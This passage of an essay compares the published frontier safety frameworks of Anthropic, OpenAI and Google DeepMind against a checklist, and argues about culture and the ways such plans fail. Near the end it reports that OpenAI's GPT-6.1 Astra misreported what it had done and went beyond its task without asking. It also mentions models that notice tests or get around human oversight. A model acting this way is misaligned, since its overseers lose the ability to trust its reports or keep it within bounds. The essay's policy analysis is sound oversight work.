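Nobody can measure a risk of one in 2,000 for a system that doesn't exist yet, and a published limit wouldn't make the estimates reliable. But the company would have to count its risky decisions and defend its estimate for each. If it couldn't show that the risk was low enough, it would have to make fewer risky decisions or keep its models below the level at which a catastrophe is plausible. Stelling and colleagues also favor a stated limit because outsiders can see when a company relaxes it. A company with no stated limit still accepts some risk through the safeguards it chooses, but nobody else knows how much.

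### The leading developers against the list

The table compares the published documents of the three companies that did best in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. "Specified" means an outsider with access could tell whether the company had done what it promised. "Partial" means the company addresses the item but leaves out something essential, and "absent" means no known public commitment.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
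|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and warning signs | Partial: three scenarios, no test of which applies | Partial: tracks whether models notice tests, limits unpublished | Partial: researchers state assumptions, no company response |
| Safety argument for each stage | Partial: risk reports, but no stage beyond automated research | Partial: safety cases are still an aspiration | Partial: outlined by researchers |
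| Evidence before training, use and release | Partial: some analysis can follow internal use | Partial: reviews at each stage, few pass marks | Partial: weaker for internal use |
| Stop and restart rules | Partial: delay depends on rivals | Partial: clear on alarms, vague on restarting | Absent: earlier pause wording dropped |
| Decision-maker who can say no | Specified: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partial: vetoes over training, less clear elsewhere | Partial: three councils, unclear powers |
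| Security matched to the threat | Partial: no promise to stop top state attackers | Partial: detailed containment, no full standard | Partial: levels set, not all reached |
| Staff, computing power and dates | Partial: roadmap and staff moves, no full budget | Partial: date for an AI researcher, no safety budget | Absent |
| Outside verification | Specified: review required in stated cases | Partial: limited pilots | Partial: general promise to share information |
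| Fallback | Partial: would stop if it lost confidence, no test | Partial: would not build superintelligence without control, no test | Absent |
| Limit on total risk | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The marks for Google DeepMind rest partly on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the company's framework (version 3.1, last updated in April 2026), so a full reading might change some of them. OpenAI's marks are also provisional, because the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the old framework dates from 2023.

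An arrangement can be marked "specified" without being good. Anthropic says who decides, but one of the two people is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Still, when Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, Anthropic scored 75% and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

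Anthropic gets its other "specified" mark because its policy sets out when an outside reviewer must examine a risk report and what the reviewer should cover, including whether the analysis is rigorous and how to reduce the risk. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found nothing in OpenAI's framework that requires the company to tell any outside body when tests show an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI's newer documents are stronger than its older ones, but they don't fit together well. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its judgements about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, which leaves unclear when the group must take part. According to OpenAI, the framework it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A regulator who read only that framework would miss much of what the company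 says it does.

### Meeting every item and still failing

A company could fill in all ten rows and still lose control of its systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws are not enough. "We need to talk about culture", he wrote, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Mowshowitz agrees that people determined to get around a rule usually find a way. The Hugging Face breach gives this objection some support, since OpenAI concluded that it had failed to use safeguards it already had.

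The list offers some protection against a poor culture. Outside evaluators can find a safeguard that nobody has switched on, and a safety chief with a veto doesn't need the whole company to agree. Staff can also help if they have enough information. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, all full-time employees get the complete safety roadmap and many get the complete risk reports, so they can notice when the public versions leave out something important. But no document can make employees willing to raise a problem that might delay a launch.

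The plan could also fail because the science is wrong. If a misaligned model passes every test and the reviewers all accept the same mistaken argument, the company will meet its own conditions and go ahead. More rules wouldn't fix this. The company can only reduce the danger by keeping each step in capability small, using tests likely to fail for different reasons, and not treating a lack of bad results as proof of safety. Someone who thinks these measures can't work on superintelligence should reject any plan that ends in building it, however complete.

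A more practical worry is that a complete-looking plan could do harm by reassuring people. Regulators might relax, and employees might stop asking questions, because every section was filled in. A company could guard against this by publishing how often each check has led it to say no. OpenAI has at least one such case, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. If every model passed a company's checks for years while its models kept causing incidents, outsiders would have good reason to think the checks were too easy to pass.
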